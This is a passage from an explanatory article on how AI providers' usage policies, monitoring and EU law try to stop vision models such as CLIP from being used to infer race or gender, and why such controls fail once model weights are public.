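Providers of newer models rely more on usage policies, because their models can answer almost any question about a picture and have no separate gender function to remove. OpenAI's October 2025 policy forbids customers from classifying people by their biometric data, including to infer sensitive attributes. In 2024, Anthropic banned analyzing biometric data to infer traits such as race or religion. Google's December 2024 policy for generative AI is less specific, and prohibits tracking people without their consent and using biometric data without legally required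 consent.

A policy against inferring race or gender doesn't prevent a model from doing it. Yang and colleagues obtained race and gender labels for X users from OpenAI's models, partly from profile photographs. But a company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor requests for suspicious patterns, close customers' accounts and train the model to refuse. These controls could also obstruct legitimate audits, since a request to label the race of 10,000 faces may look the same whether it comes from a civil rights group or an advertiser.

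### When the model is already public

None of these controls is available for CLIP. OpenAI published the model's *weights*, the learned numbers that determine its output, so anyone with a copy can run it offline, even if OpenAI later deletes the files. OpenAI can't see the labels people type or cut off their access. The model card's list of excluded uses is advice, and the MIT licence on OpenAI's code repository doesn't restrict how people use the software.

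A developer could try to remove race and gender from the next public model before releasing it. But after Shkabrii and colleagues tried to separate gender from CLIP's embeddings, a small neural network could still recover it. Anyone with some labelled faces could train such a network.

The law can still apply to people who use a public model. The EU's ban covers use as well as sale, so a German retailer that sorts its customers by race with a free copy of CLIP is subject to the same ban as one that buys a commercial product. The retailer also can't blame OpenAI, which released a general model and did not choose the labels.

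Enforcement depends on someone finding out that the landlord used the software. An offline model sends no record of its use, and a rejected tenant knows only that they were rejected. Regulators may learn of the software through a complaint, an inspection or an employee who reports it. They may also notice a suspicious pattern in the landlord's decisions, but a landlord with four flats makes too few decisions to show a clear one.

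The AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so its ban doesn't stop an intelligence agency from sorting a crowd by race. It also exempts private individuals who use AI for purely personal reasons, such as someone who downloads strangers' photographs and sorts them with CLIP.
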